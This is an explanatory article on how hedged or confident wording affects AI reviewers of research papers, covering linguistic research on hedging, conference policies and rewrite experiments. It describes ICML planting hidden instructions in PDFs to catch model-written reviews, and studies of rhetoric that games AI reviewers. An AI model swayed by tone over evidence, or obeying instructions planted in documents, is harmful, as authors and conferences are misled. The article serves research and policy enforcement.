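# Hedged and Confident Phrasing in Automated Evaluation of Scientific Writing

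## Hedges, boosters and AI reviewers

Conference organisers, reviewers and authors now use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to assess research papers. Researchers have begun to test whether these assessments depend on how firmly a paper's claims are worded, as well as on its findings.

Suppose a team trains an image classifier twice, once with a filter on its training data and once without, and counts 12% fewer errors with the filter. The team can report the finding in three wordings:

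- Plain: "The filter reduces errors by 12% on the test set."
- Hedged: "The filter appears to reduce errors by 12% on the test set."
- Boosted: "The filter clearly reduces errors by 12% on the test set."

All three sentences report the same experiment, number, test set and direction of effect, but they differ in how firmly the team commits to the claim. The team counted the errors directly but inferred from two training runs that the filter reduced them, and "appears to" applies to that inference. Readers of the hedged version learn that the authors are holding something back, but not why. The authors may distrust a comparison of only two runs, or they may hedge everything they write.

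A hedge is a word or phrase that limits the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "appears to". A booster strengthens that commitment, as "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrates" do. Together they strongly affect a text's expressed confidence, which is how certain it sounds regardless of how strong its evidence is.

Most of what linguists know about hedges and boosters in research writing comes from Ken Hyland, who has counted them in journal articles and interviewed the scientists who write such articles. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, defines a hedge as any expression that signals either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The second part of the definition covers writers who are quite sure but hedge out of tact or convention. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, describes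 boosters as expressing certainty and also marking solidarity with readers, who are expected to find the point as obvious as the writer does.

Hedging is common in published research. In 240 articles from eight disciplines, totalling 1.4 million words, Hyland found 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per thousand words. Marketing papers had 20.0 hedges per thousand words and philosophy papers 18.5, compared with 13.6 in biology and fewer than ten in physics and the two branches of engineering studied. *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* (Hyland, 1998), an earlier study of 56 papers, also reported wide variation between fields.

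None of those eight disciplines is computer science, where most AI reviewing happens. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched 504 machine learning papers for a fixed list of words and found 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per thousand words. Hyland, by contrast, checked that each match worked as a hedge in its context, but checking can only lower a count, so this doesn't explain why his counts were higher. Either the later list was much shorter or machine learning researchers hedge far less than researchers in Hyland's disciplines.

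### Why scientists hedge

The plainest reason for hedging is accuracy. Scientists often write "X may cause Y" instead of "X causes Y" because, as Hyland puts it, the first specifies the actual state of knowledge. *Stance and engagement* quotes biologists studying how freezing produces embolisms, the air blockages that stop water moving through a plant. They wrote that rapid freezing and thawing in the laboratory "may cause artifactual formation of embolism", and that such experiments may not show how much forms in a natural winter. Without the "may", they would have asserted that laboratory work in their field produces false results, which they had not shown.

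A hedge also leaves room for other explanations. Hyland writes that hedges give readers space to dispute an interpretation, since the writer offers one reading of the data and concedes that a colleague might defend another. Scientists have reason to do this when samples are small, results are preliminary or measuring techniques are imperfect. Hedging also serves the writer's own interests. Researchers build their reputations on the strongest claims the evidence will support, and one who wrote "suggests" loses less when a later experiment overturns the result.

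Writers also hedge out of courtesy. Colleagues decide whether a field accepts a claim, and a flat assertion treats the matter as settled. Hyland's *Writing without conviction?* (1996), a study of 26 molecular biology articles, describes hedging as a way to anticipate opposition with "precision, caution, and diplomatic deference". A biologist Hyland interviewed for the later work said the field does not encourage people to "nail their colours to the mast", since they might not get published.

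Hyland compared research articles with university textbooks in the same three disciplines and found almost three times as many hedges in the articles. Textbook authors mostly arrange knowledge that a field already accepts, while article authors ask experts to accept something new. So the amount of hedging depends at least roughly on how well established a claim is, and not only on the writer's timidity.

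Not every scholar approves of hedging, and the pressure to sound sure is much older than automated reviewing. A sociologist told Hyland that the best-known people in the field had taken extreme positions, and said of those who use words like "suggest" that "no one knows their work".

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and returns a review with scores. It is one kind of LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts, such as school essays or chatbot answers.

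The reviewer that Macharla Vasu and colleagues set up is typical of the simple kind. The model receives the paper as text, with the authors' names, the appendices and the images removed and the figure captions left in. With it comes a page of instructions. These cast the model as a reviewer for a leading machine learning conference and tell it to judge strictly on the content provided, without "unwarranted benefit of the doubt to vague or unconvincing sections". A rubric follows, with four criteria:

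- soundness: whether the method is valid and logically consistent
- significance: whether the contribution is meaningful and new
- evidence: whether the experiments support the claims
- clarity: whether the paper is precise and well organised

The last item is a rating scale from 1 to 10 with a verbal label for each point. A 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold, a 6 means marginally above it, and a 10 means a landmark contribution.

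The model returns short statements of strengths and weaknesses, suggestions for the authors, a sub-score from 1 to 4 on each criterion and an overall rating from 1 to 10. It also gives a "confidence" score from 1 to 5, which reflects how certain the reviewer is about its own review, not how confident the paper sounds. The rubric doesn't mention hedging. If cautious wording lowers a paper's scores, the preference must come from the model itself or from how it interprets one of the criteria.

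Larger systems use more steps. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used a system that reviewed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the model could run code to check mathematics and search the web for related work, and that it criticised its own draft before writing the final review.

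### Why a raw correlation shows little

Heavily hedged papers might well score lower than confident ones even if the AI reviewer ignored wording, because the quality of the evidence affects both the wording and the score. A team with a small, noisy experiment has reason to write "may" where a team with a large, clean one would write "demonstrates", and its paper also deserves a lower score. Counting the hedges in a few thousand papers and comparing their scores is therefore not enough to show a bias against hedging.

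Paper quality can be a confound, a factor that influences both phrasing and review scores and can make them move together. It can also hide a real effect. If weak papers tended to overclaim, boosters would be more common in poor work, and a reviewer that rewarded boosters might show no correlation between boosters and scores. Statistical adjustment helps only to the extent that someone can measure a paper's quality independently, which is what peer review is meant to do.

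Macharla Vasu and colleagues avoided this confound by changing a paper's wording but not its content, then giving each version to the same reviewer. They found that AI reviewers tend to score the hedged version lower. They demonstrated the rewriting on the passage of their own introduction that explains the confound. In the original, papers in different styles "also differ in their research content and quality". In the boosted version they "invariably differ", and in the hedged version they "tend also to differ". "Invariably" is arguably a stronger claim than the original, which illustrates how hard it is to change only the tone of a sentence.

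### Where AI reviewing is in use

Artificial intelligence conferences have gone furthest in using AI reviewers, largely because of their own growth. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 committee members. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues report that generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

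AAAI had ruled out numerical ratings and automated accept-or-reject decisions from the model, so wording could affect a paper's outcome there only through the text of the AI review and how people interpreted it. Biswas and colleagues later ran a survey that drew 5,834 voluntary responses. In it, 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Respondents generally liked the AI reviews and rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the widest margin for finding technical errors. However, they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues.

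Unofficial use is harder to measure and may matter more. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let its 2026 reviewers use language models to write reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 of that year's reviews, using labels from a commercial AI-text detector that had classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. That figure is an estimate, and some reviewers may have chosen a rating themselves and used a model only to write the prose. Still, the reviews included ratings, so a model's bias toward certain wording could have directly affected the scores. ICLR holds reviewers responsible for the reviews they post, and can reject the submissions of those who post false claims or invented references.

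The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set stricter rules for 2026, assigning each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A prohibits language models at every stage of reviewing. Policy B allows reviewers to use a model to ask about the paper's concepts, look for related work and polish their finished prose, but not to ask it for a summary, for strengths and weaknesses, or for a review. Neither policy therefore allows an AI reviewer in the sense used here.

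To enforce Policy A, the organisers chose two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the submitted PDF telling any language model to include them in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 people who had promised not to use a model broke that promise in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML therefore rejected 497 papers for which one of these people was the designated reviewer.

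ICML's 1% and ICLR's 21% measure different things. ICML looked only at reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and its trap mostly catches those who give the PDF to a model and paste its answer into their review. The true rate of violations must be higher than 1%, and Baumann and colleagues call such a policy impossible to enforce.

Other venues are still gathering evidence. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to review each paper unassisted, with open-ended help from a model, or with more structured help. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, then assess the reviews without knowing what help, if any, each reviewer had.

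Authors can also get feedback from a model before peer review. In January 2026, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool ahead of the submission deadline, and about 4,500 papers went through it. Reviewers never saw the results, but feedback at that stage can still change a paper because the authors have time to reword it.

Journals have also used the technology for other jobs. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* reports that the Institute of Physics Publishing built a tool that compares peer reviews and piloted it on about 500,000 of them. The wording of the paper matters much less here because the model is applied to the reviews.

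ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* for its 2027 meeting permits limited help from AI tools and requires reviewers to disclose it. Reviewers who use a model to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. The organisers suggest that reviewers consider skipping the model and submitting the original.

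## Deciding when a lower score for hedged writing is a mistake

An AI reviewer may be right to give a hedged paper a lower score. Reviewers should care whether a paper's claims match its evidence and whether they can tell what the authors did, and a change of wording can affect both. Anyone testing an AI reviewer must therefore decide beforehand which differences in score would be mistakes.

In the *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), the most important question is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a submission's claims. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims. A paper can thus become acceptable through more modest wording alone.

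### Four combinations of evidence and wording

The team that trained an image classifier with and without a filter on its data would have strong evidence for the filter if it repeated the comparison 20 times and the classifier made fewer errors with the filter every time. A single comparison would provide only weak evidence. In either case, the team could write that the filter "reduces errors" or that it "appears to reduce errors".

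| | Firm wording | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | High score, with no extra credit for sounding sure | The same score, perhaps with a suggestion to write more firmly |
| **Weak evidence** | Low score for the evidence, and criticism of the claim for going beyond it | Low score for the evidence, but no criticism of the claim |

Twenty consistent comparisons support a stronger claim than "appears to reduce". A good reviewer might tell the team to drop "appears to", but the hedge doesn't make the experiments less sound or the finding less important.

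"Reduces" is an overclaim when the evidence is a single comparison. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines overstatement as wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's own evidence supports, and calls the corresponding ideal "evidential proportionality". "Appears to reduce" comes closer to that ideal. The reviewer should still mark the evidence as weak in both papers, since a hedge doesn't add any training runs, but the firm paper also overclaims. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* similarly state that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being up front about their limitations. NeurIPS had already given its main-track reviewers this instruction in 2025.

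An AI reviewer that ignored wording altogether would therefore fall short of the standard, because it would treat strong papers correctly but let overclaiming pass in weak ones. Giving the cautious version a lower score, however, is wrong whether the evidence is strong or weak, so a tester can identify that error without first grading every paper's evidence. That grading is difficult. James and colleagues had language models score claims for overstatement and asked two PhD-level evaluators to rate 30 of the same claims. Agreement between the models and the evaluators was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

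Reviewers also score how clearly a paper communicates, and cautious phrasing can make it less clear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, accept that clarity and exposition legitimately matter. They are concerned about changes in presentation that alter judgements of scientific merit. On the rubric that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used, a reviewer who found a heavily hedged paper hard to follow could fairly lower its clarity score, but would need some other reason to lower its soundness or evidence score. The overall rating is harder to judge because it combines all of these, and a small drop might come from clarity alone.

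### Three kinds of hedging

All of this assumes that the firm and cautious versions report the same science. Whether they do depends on what the authors are hedging. People use the word for at least three things:

- qualifying an inference: "These results suggest that the filter removes mislabelled images."
- narrowing a claim's scope: "The filter reduces errors on the two photo collections we tested."
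- hedging a plain report: "We attempted to count the errors on the test set."

Hedges are most appropriate in inferences. The team counted errors but did not check which images the filter had removed, so something else about the smaller training set might explain the improvement. "Suggest" marks the step from what the team measured to what it concluded. A reviewer who can see the measurements can judge that step directly, and should reach the same judgement if the team writes "show" instead.

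Narrowing the scope changes the claim itself. If the team had also tested medical scans and satellite images, a sentence about only the two photo collections would leave out part of what it found, and a reviewer could fairly judge the stated contribution to be smaller. If the team tested only the photo collections, it has no evidence for the broader claim, and the narrow one leaves out none of its findings. Li and colleagues vary caution and scope separately, with one set of rewrites that state claims more or less cautiously and another that tie them more or less closely to the settings tested. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their rewriting model not to change scope.

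Hedging a report of one's own work is odd because authors normally know what they did. A reader of "we attempted to count the errors" will wonder whether the count failed. Some of the sample rewrites that Macharla Vasu and colleagues published have this problem. In the cautious version, "We therefore evaluate" from their own methods section became "We therefore attempt to assess", and a framework for changing a paper's style "while preserving" its content became one "seeking to preserve" it. Someone who read only the cautious version could reasonably conclude that the researchers were unsure whether they had succeeded, which is a difference in content as well as tone. In a rewritten passage of results, the largest effect "appears to occur" for one reviewer model, although the researchers only had to find the largest number in their own table.

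Marking down sentences like these may be fair, at least on clarity. The rewriting instructions called for more hedging in general and did not distinguish inferences from reports of procedure, so part of any drop in score could be a reaction to strange writing. The number of hedges is less of a concern. The cautious versions had 13.6 per thousand words, which is about nine times the rate in the originals but close to Hyland's average for other disciplines.

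### The case for treating hedging as evidence

Someone could accept that hedging an inference leaves the experiment unchanged and still defend a lower score for it. Their argument would run as follows:

1. Authors know things about their work that they don't report, such as failed runs and results that vanished when they changed a setting.
2. Authors who trust a result less tend to hedge it more.
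3. A hedged result is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a reviewer who wants accurate scores should take the hedge into account.

Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose that 60 of every 100 results are sound, and that authors hedge 30% of the sound results and 50% of the unsound ones. They then hedge 18 sound results and 20 unsound ones, which gives:

- chance that a hedged result is sound: 18 / (18 + 20) = 0.47
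- chance that an unhedged result is sound: 42 / (42 + 20) = 0.68

If the premises hold, hedging is evidence about a result. A reader who knew nothing else about the result would start at a probability of 0.60, and would be right to lower it on seeing a hedge and raise it on seeing none. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new information.

But a reviewer does know something else, because the paper describes the experiment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 75% of the sound results and 25% of the unsound ones come with strong evidence on the page. Suppose also that authors decide whether to hedge by looking at that evidence, hedging 20% of strongly supported results and 60% of weakly supported ones. These assumptions reproduce the totals above exactly, but they also let us separate the results by strength of evidence:

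| Evidence on the page | Hedged results that are sound | Unhedged results that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 of 11 (82%) | 36 of 44 (82%) |
| Weak | 9 of 27 (33%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| All results | 18 of 38 (47%) | 42 of 62 (68%) |

Among results with equally good evidence, the hedged ones are as likely to be sound as the others. The hedge was informative only as a sign of how strong the evidence was, and the reviewer can now read the evidence directly. A reviewer who lowers the score for weak evidence and again for the hedge counts the same weakness twice.

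Real authors know things that their papers leave out, so a hedge may still be somewhat informative. Suppose that among the strongly supported results, authors hedge 20% of the sound ones but 25% of the unsound ones, because they remember a failed run that they left out. A hedge would then lower the chance that such a result is sound from 82% to 78%. This drop is much smaller than the gap between 68% and 47%, and a reviewer can make better use of the hedge by asking the authors what made them cautious.

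The second premise also depends on authors choosing their words to match their confidence. Rewording a paper takes almost no effort, so authors who learn that hedges lower scores can remove them. If those with unsound results cut their hedging from 50% to 30% while the others change nothing, a hedged result is sound 60% of the time, the same as any result, and the reviewer can no longer learn anything from the hedge. If they cut it to 10%, a hedged result is sound 82% of the time, and a reviewer who still penalised hedges would be marking down the better work. This is plausible because authors with the most flaws to hide have the most to gain from sounding sure. Wording can also fail to reflect confidence when authors hedge from habit or courtesy.

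In experiments where a language model rewrites each paper without changing its evidence, the added hedges reflect no private knowledge about the research. Someone defending the lower score can reply that the AI reviewer cannot detect this, because it sees only one version of the paper, and that it may be applying a rule of thumb that works reasonably well on ordinary papers. That could explain the lower score but would not make it correct, since the same experiment has received two different grades. However, a matched pair cannot show whether the rule helps or hurts on average, because that depends on how much wording reveals about real research beyond the visible evidence.

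### Whether weaker research hedges more

Psychology offers a partial test, because researchers there have repeated many published experiments to check the results. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) collected 299 such attempts from psychology and behavioural economics. In each, a team other than the original authors registered its plans in advance and reran the study. A replication generally counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and 42% succeeded.

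The researchers then tried to predict which studies would replicate. Their baseline model used facts about each study, including its topic, number of participants, effect size and p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect). It also used facts about the authors and the replication project. A fuller model added the language of each study's write-up. They fitted both models on about 80% of the studies, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for 10,000 random splits.

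The baseline model ranked a study that replicated above one that didn't 69.6% of the time. Adding the language raised this to 72.5%, and the combined model beat the baseline in 70% of the splits. Language alone did about as well as the baseline facts alone, which suggests the two carry much of the same information. When the researchers trained on articles from before 2012 and tested on 63 later studies, the gain was larger, from 67.3% to 82.0%, but that is a single split with a small test set. The language of abstracts did not improve the predictions.

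Wording does seem to reveal something beyond the reported statistics, though on average not much, and it is less clear that hedging is what reveals it. Herzenstein and colleagues counted words from standard psychological dictionaries and tested which were associated with replication after adjusting for the other facts. Words of certainty were associated with successful replication. Words from a future-oriented dictionary, which includes "may" and "might", were associated with failure to replicate, although this link fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They conclude that researchers whose studies replicate write with more confidence, and suggest that word choice reflects researchers' hunches about whether their findings are true.

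These results give the second premise some support, but the dictionaries only loosely match hedged and confident phrasing. The most common certainty words in the studies were "all", "positive", "completed", "total" and "accuracy", which mostly describe procedures and quantities, unlike boosters such as "clearly". The future-oriented dictionary mixes "may" and "might" with "will", "predicted" and "expected", which authors need to state a hypothesis. "Showed" and "revealed", which do commit an author to a finding, were associated with studies that failed to replicate, as were upbeat words such as "strong" and "important". That association would be a reason to distrust confident writing. The researchers also tested dozens of dictionaries, and about one in twenty would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

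Six of the articles contained both a study that replicated and one that did not, which allowed a comparison within the same team's writing. Of 62 language features, 26 differed at least moderately between the two kinds of study, 20 of them in the same direction as in the main analysis. But the studies that replicated also had lower p-values and larger effects. The authors may have written more confidently because they could see these stronger numbers, which a reviewer can also see.

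Even if language predicts replication, using it to judge papers is risky. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, re-examined other researchers' model, which was trained on the text of replicated studies and applied to more than 14,000 psychology papers. They found that its predictions correlated with features such as language style, which do not cause a result to replicate. Herzenstein and colleagues warn that the language patterns they found might change once authors learn about them, and they recommend recalibrating their model as new replications appear. They also caution that their sample is small and comes only from the social sciences. It is not known whether hedging predicts anything about machine learning papers, which make up most of what AI reviewers read.

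On this evidence, a reviewer who knew only a study's wording could do slightly better than chance at guessing whether it would replicate. That does not justify lowering a paper's score when the reviewer has its full methods and results.

### What intellectual humility asks of authors

In *Aspiring to greater intellectual humility in science*, Hoekstra and Vazire (2021) describe a standard for authors that corresponds to the one for reviewers. They borrow a definition of intellectual humility from philosophy, "owning our limitations", which means believing that we have limitations, admitting them, taking them seriously, and regretting them without becoming hostile. They argue that scientists should therefore be open about a study's weaknesses and accept how those weaknesses affect its conclusions.

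They describe what this requires in each part of a paper. An abstract should mention the study's limitations, and a title should not imply that a treatment works in people if the researchers tested it only on animals. An introduction should cite conflicting evidence and should not exaggerate how new the research is. The methods section should give readers everything they need to criticise the study, including which decisions the authors made after seeing the data. In the results, authors should report every analysis they planned, whether or not it came out as they hoped.

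The discussion section matters most for hedging. Hoekstra and Vazire want conclusions to weaken as the chance of error or bias grows, and causal claims to be only as strong as the study design allows. They ask authors to include their "most damning result" and to present rival explanations in their strongest form. They also object to the common habit of listing all the limitations in one subsection and ignoring them in the rest of the paper.

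Hoekstra and Vazire want calibration, where authors word each claim as firmly as the evidence warrants. Counting words like "may" and "suggests" is a poor way to measure humility, because a team could hedge every sentence and still leave out the analysis that failed, and a team with 20 consistent comparisons can write "reduces" without arrogance. A reviewer who rewarded hedging for its own sake would also be making a mistake. "We ran this comparison only once" is more useful to a reader than "appears to", because it gives the reason for caution.

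Some scientists openly value boldness, and they have a reasonable case. Hoekstra and Vazire accept the argument that bold claims are easier to test and disprove than heavily qualified ones, but only if authors label the claims as speculation, test them and abandon them when they fail. Doing so takes some humility. *Science needs Both Humility and Audacity*, a published reply, argues for both. Others worry that qualifications make papers harder to understand. Hoekstra and Vazire answer that in science "clarity must be earned", and that authors must admit the gaps in their understanding.

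Humility may also help scientists earn the public's trust. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 participants in total. In the first, people who saw scientists as more intellectually humble tended to find them more trustworthy.

Peer reviewers can reward caution. Hoekstra and Vazire think that authors who fully own their limitations are probably at a disadvantage against those who don't, and they look to reviewers to change this. Reviewers are researchers themselves and most likely share the norm of owning limitations, and their reviews don't affect their own jobs or income. They can ask authors to be more cautious and praise those who already are. While Hoekstra and Vazire's article was under review, one of them received a review of another manuscript, suggesting that its title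 should mention the limits of the study's design. The author found the advice "refreshing and liberating", because an editor was unlikely to penalise a change that a reviewer had asked for.

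## Making matched versions of a paper and checking that the science survived

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied wording by comparing existing papers. Their sample was 99,277 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of research quality. They gave three ChatGPT models the title and abstract of each article, along with the instructions written for the assessment's human reviewers, and averaged the scores. They then checked whether an abstract's language was associated with higher scores from ChatGPT, experts, or both.

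The main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses words per sentence and syllables per word to estimate the school grade a reader would need. ChatGPT gave significantly higher scores to abstracts in more complex language in 23 of 34 fields, and lower scores in one. Expert scores rose with complexity in only nine fields and fell in six. In engineering, for example, the correlation with complexity was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for experts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

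ChatGPT scored longer abstracts higher in 22 fields, including history and philosophy, and lower in seven, including clinical medicine. Expert scores rose with length in three fields and fell in 12.

The expert scores make this design better than a simple correlation. If complex abstracts just described better research, experts should favour them about as strongly as ChatGPT does. But the individual expert scores no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. Averaging hides differences between articles from the same department, which weakens any correlation with expert opinion. The researchers also had individual scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields, and ChatGPT's scores were again more closely tied to complexity than the individual scores were. But one of them had estimated those individual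 scores.

Papers that differ in wording usually differ in subject and method too, so even perfect expert scores would leave a confound. An abstract can have long words because it describes immunohistochemistry or a hierarchical Bayesian model, and ChatGPT may favour the method rather than the prose. Earlier work on tourism research, which Kousha and Thelwall cite, found that ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to studies with complex statistical methods and lower scores to surveys. Kousha and Thelwall say they did not test cause and effect. They also did not measure hedging.

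Content-preserving rewrites avoid this by turning one paper into a matched pair of versions meant to differ only in the wording under test.

### How a model rewrites a paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues started with 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over 21 subject areas. They converted each PDF to text, keeping tables and equations in place. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, then rewrote each paper once in confident wording and once in hedged wording. For a separate comparison, it also produced versions in the style of native and non-native English writers.

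The prompts for the confident and hedged versions mirror each other. For the hedged version, the researchers asked for more hedges, fewer boosters, weaker verbs and phrasing that leaves more room for other interpretations. For the confident version, they asked for the opposite. They wanted both to pass as the work of an experienced researcher, so they ruled out self-deprecation in one and promotional language in the other. Both prompts also contained rules for protecting the content:

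- Keep every fact, claim, result, number and citation.
- Leave technical terms and names exactly as they are.
- Add nothing, and keep roughly the same length.
- Describe earlier research as firmly as the original does.
- Delete references to the appendix, which the AI reviewers would not receive.

Claude rewrote each section without access to the rest of the paper. This kept each task within the model's limits and stopped it from carrying material between sections. The researchers allowed changes in certainty only where the original meaning permitted them, but a model given only the abstract cannot determine whether "reduces errors" rests on one training run or twenty. It may also hedge a claim in the abstract but leave it firm in the conclusion, an inconsistency that a reviewer could fairly criticise.

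Claude Opus 5 did all the rewriting, so every AI reviewer received the same texts, and differences between reviewers cannot come from differences in the rewrites. But any quirk of that model affects the whole experiment. Li and colleagues used two rewriting models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that the score gap between opposite versions depended partly on which model had written them.

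### Rewriting more freely, or hardly at all

Li and colleagues gave their models much more freedom. They collected the LaTeX source (typesetting code) of 120 ICLR submissions and had each model work as an agent on the complete project. The agent could reword and reorganise the text, edit captions and tables, and change how the paper presented some of its numbers. Each rewrite cost about five dollars.

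A program then compared the protected parts of each version, including citations, cross-references, image files, equations, code and the bibliography, with the original. If any had changed, the agent had to repair them. The researchers discarded versions that still failed the check or no longer compiled into a PDF.

An agent with the whole paper can check a claim against the results before making it stronger or weaker. Claude could not do this when it had only a single section. But the program would not detect it if "on most datasets" became "on all datasets". Only the instructions in the prompt protected the meaning of the prose, and Li and colleagues did not require each sentence to keep its exact meaning.

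Li and colleagues' cautious rewrites also changed how new a paper says its work is, because one instruction covered both novelty and how firmly the paper states its claims. A lower score could therefore come from the contribution sounding less original. The same instruction asked for "boundary language", which overlaps with the separate rewrites that narrow a paper's scope. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and warn against attributing any result to a single linguistic feature.

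At the other extreme, a program can insert or delete individual words. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this to their finished rewrites, using word lists based on Hyland's work and some simple rules. They made three extra versions, which appear here with the two they started from:

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Confident, boosters removed | 0.7 | 1.4 |
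| Confident, hedges added | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Hedged, boosters added | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Hedged | 13.6 | 0.8 |

Comparing the confident version with and without added hedges isolates the effect of hedging better than any other comparison in either study, because hedges increase tenfold, boosters barely change, and no language model has reworded the surrounding sentences. AI reviewers scored the version with added hedges lower.

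A program that edits from a word list doesn't distinguish a simple count from an inference, so it can add a hedge to either. Adding boosters to heavily hedged text is riskier because it can produce phrases like "clearly may", which a reviewer might mark down as muddled. All three versions also contain any changes Claude made in the first rewrite.

Word lists also miss some of the ways scientists express caution. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from Pei and Jurgens: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." The sentence is very uncertain but contains no hedge words. Conversely, a word list would wrongly count "suggests" as a hedge in "the model suggests a molecule".

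### What the checks can and cannot detect

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran several automatic checks on all 504 papers. Some tested whether the wording had changed as intended, and others whether the content had stayed the same.

| Measure | Original | Confident version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 1.5 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Boosters per 1,000 words | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
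| Embedding similarity to original | – | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Vocabulary similarity to original | – | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| AlignScore | – | 0.965 | 0.895 |
| AlignScore without hedges and boosters | – | 0.965 | 0.935 |
| Sentences identical to original | – | 80.2% | 71.9% |
| Identical without hedges and boosters | – | 81.6% | 73.9% |

The hedge and booster counts confirm that Claude followed its instructions, but they also show that it changed the hedging unevenly. The originals had so few hedges that the confident version could lose only 0.7 per thousand words, while the hedged version gained 12.1, about 95% of the difference between the two. For hedging, though not for boosters, the experiment therefore mostly compares ordinary machine learning prose with heavily hedged prose.

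**Embedding similarity** compares passages using an embedding model, which converts each one into a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Passages about similar things point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, with 1 meaning they are identical. Macharla Vasu and colleagues divided each paper into passages, matched each passage to its closest counterpart and averaged the results, because comparing long documents as a whole can make them look more similar than they are.

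The scores of 0.999 and 0.998 are less reassuring than they look because embeddings mostly capture what a passage is about. With one widely used model, Truong and colleagues found a similarity of 0.81 between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 between the first sentence and "There is no doubt that global warming is real". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in one copy of a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 between the two copies. Negating one of the copies gave 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

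Those examples come from other embedding models, but the 2026 experiment has a similar problem. The version in the style of a non-native writer had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the same as the originals, and an embedding similarity of 0.998. The hedged version had nine times as many hedges and also scored 0.998. The similarity score therefore cannot show whether the added hedging changed what the papers claim.

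A vocabulary similarity check compares how often words and word pairs appear in the two versions, giving less weight to those found in many documents (a method called TF-IDF). It would detect a rewrite that replaced technical terms, but it is much less sensitive to words like "may", "not" and "all", which appear in nearly every paper and can change a claim completely.

**AlignScore**, a model that estimates how well one text supports the factual claims in another, is the most useful of the content checks. Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran it in both directions between the original and the rewrite, then averaged the two results. The hedged version scored 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds of rewrite. When they deleted the listed hedges and boosters, the score rose to 0.935, which they take as a sign that AlignScore reacts to the hedges themselves.

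That explains 0.04 of the hedged version's 0.105 shortfall from a perfect score. The remaining 0.065 is nearly twice the confident version's shortfall of 0.035. The hedged versions may have drifted further from the originals in ways the word lists don't cover, but deleting words also leaves broken sentences, which could lower the score.

Averaging the two directions can also hide a change in meaning. "The filter reduces errors" supports "the filter may reduce errors", but not the other way around. A rewrite could score 1 in the first direction and 0.79 in the second, and still average 0.895. Averaging over a whole paper has a similar effect, because one altered claim among several hundred sentences hardly changes the average, even if it is the paper's main result.

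Deleting the listed words raised the share of sentences in the hedged version that were identical to the original only from 71.9% to 73.9%. Most of the altered sentences therefore still differed, whereas almost all of them should have matched if Claude had only inserted and removed words from the lists.

Many of those differences may be harmless. Deleting "may" from "the filter may reduce errors" leaves "the filter reduce errors", which does not match "the filter reduces errors" even though only the hedge changed. The check cannot distinguish this kind of mismatch from a changed claim.

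### Hedges on methods and numbers

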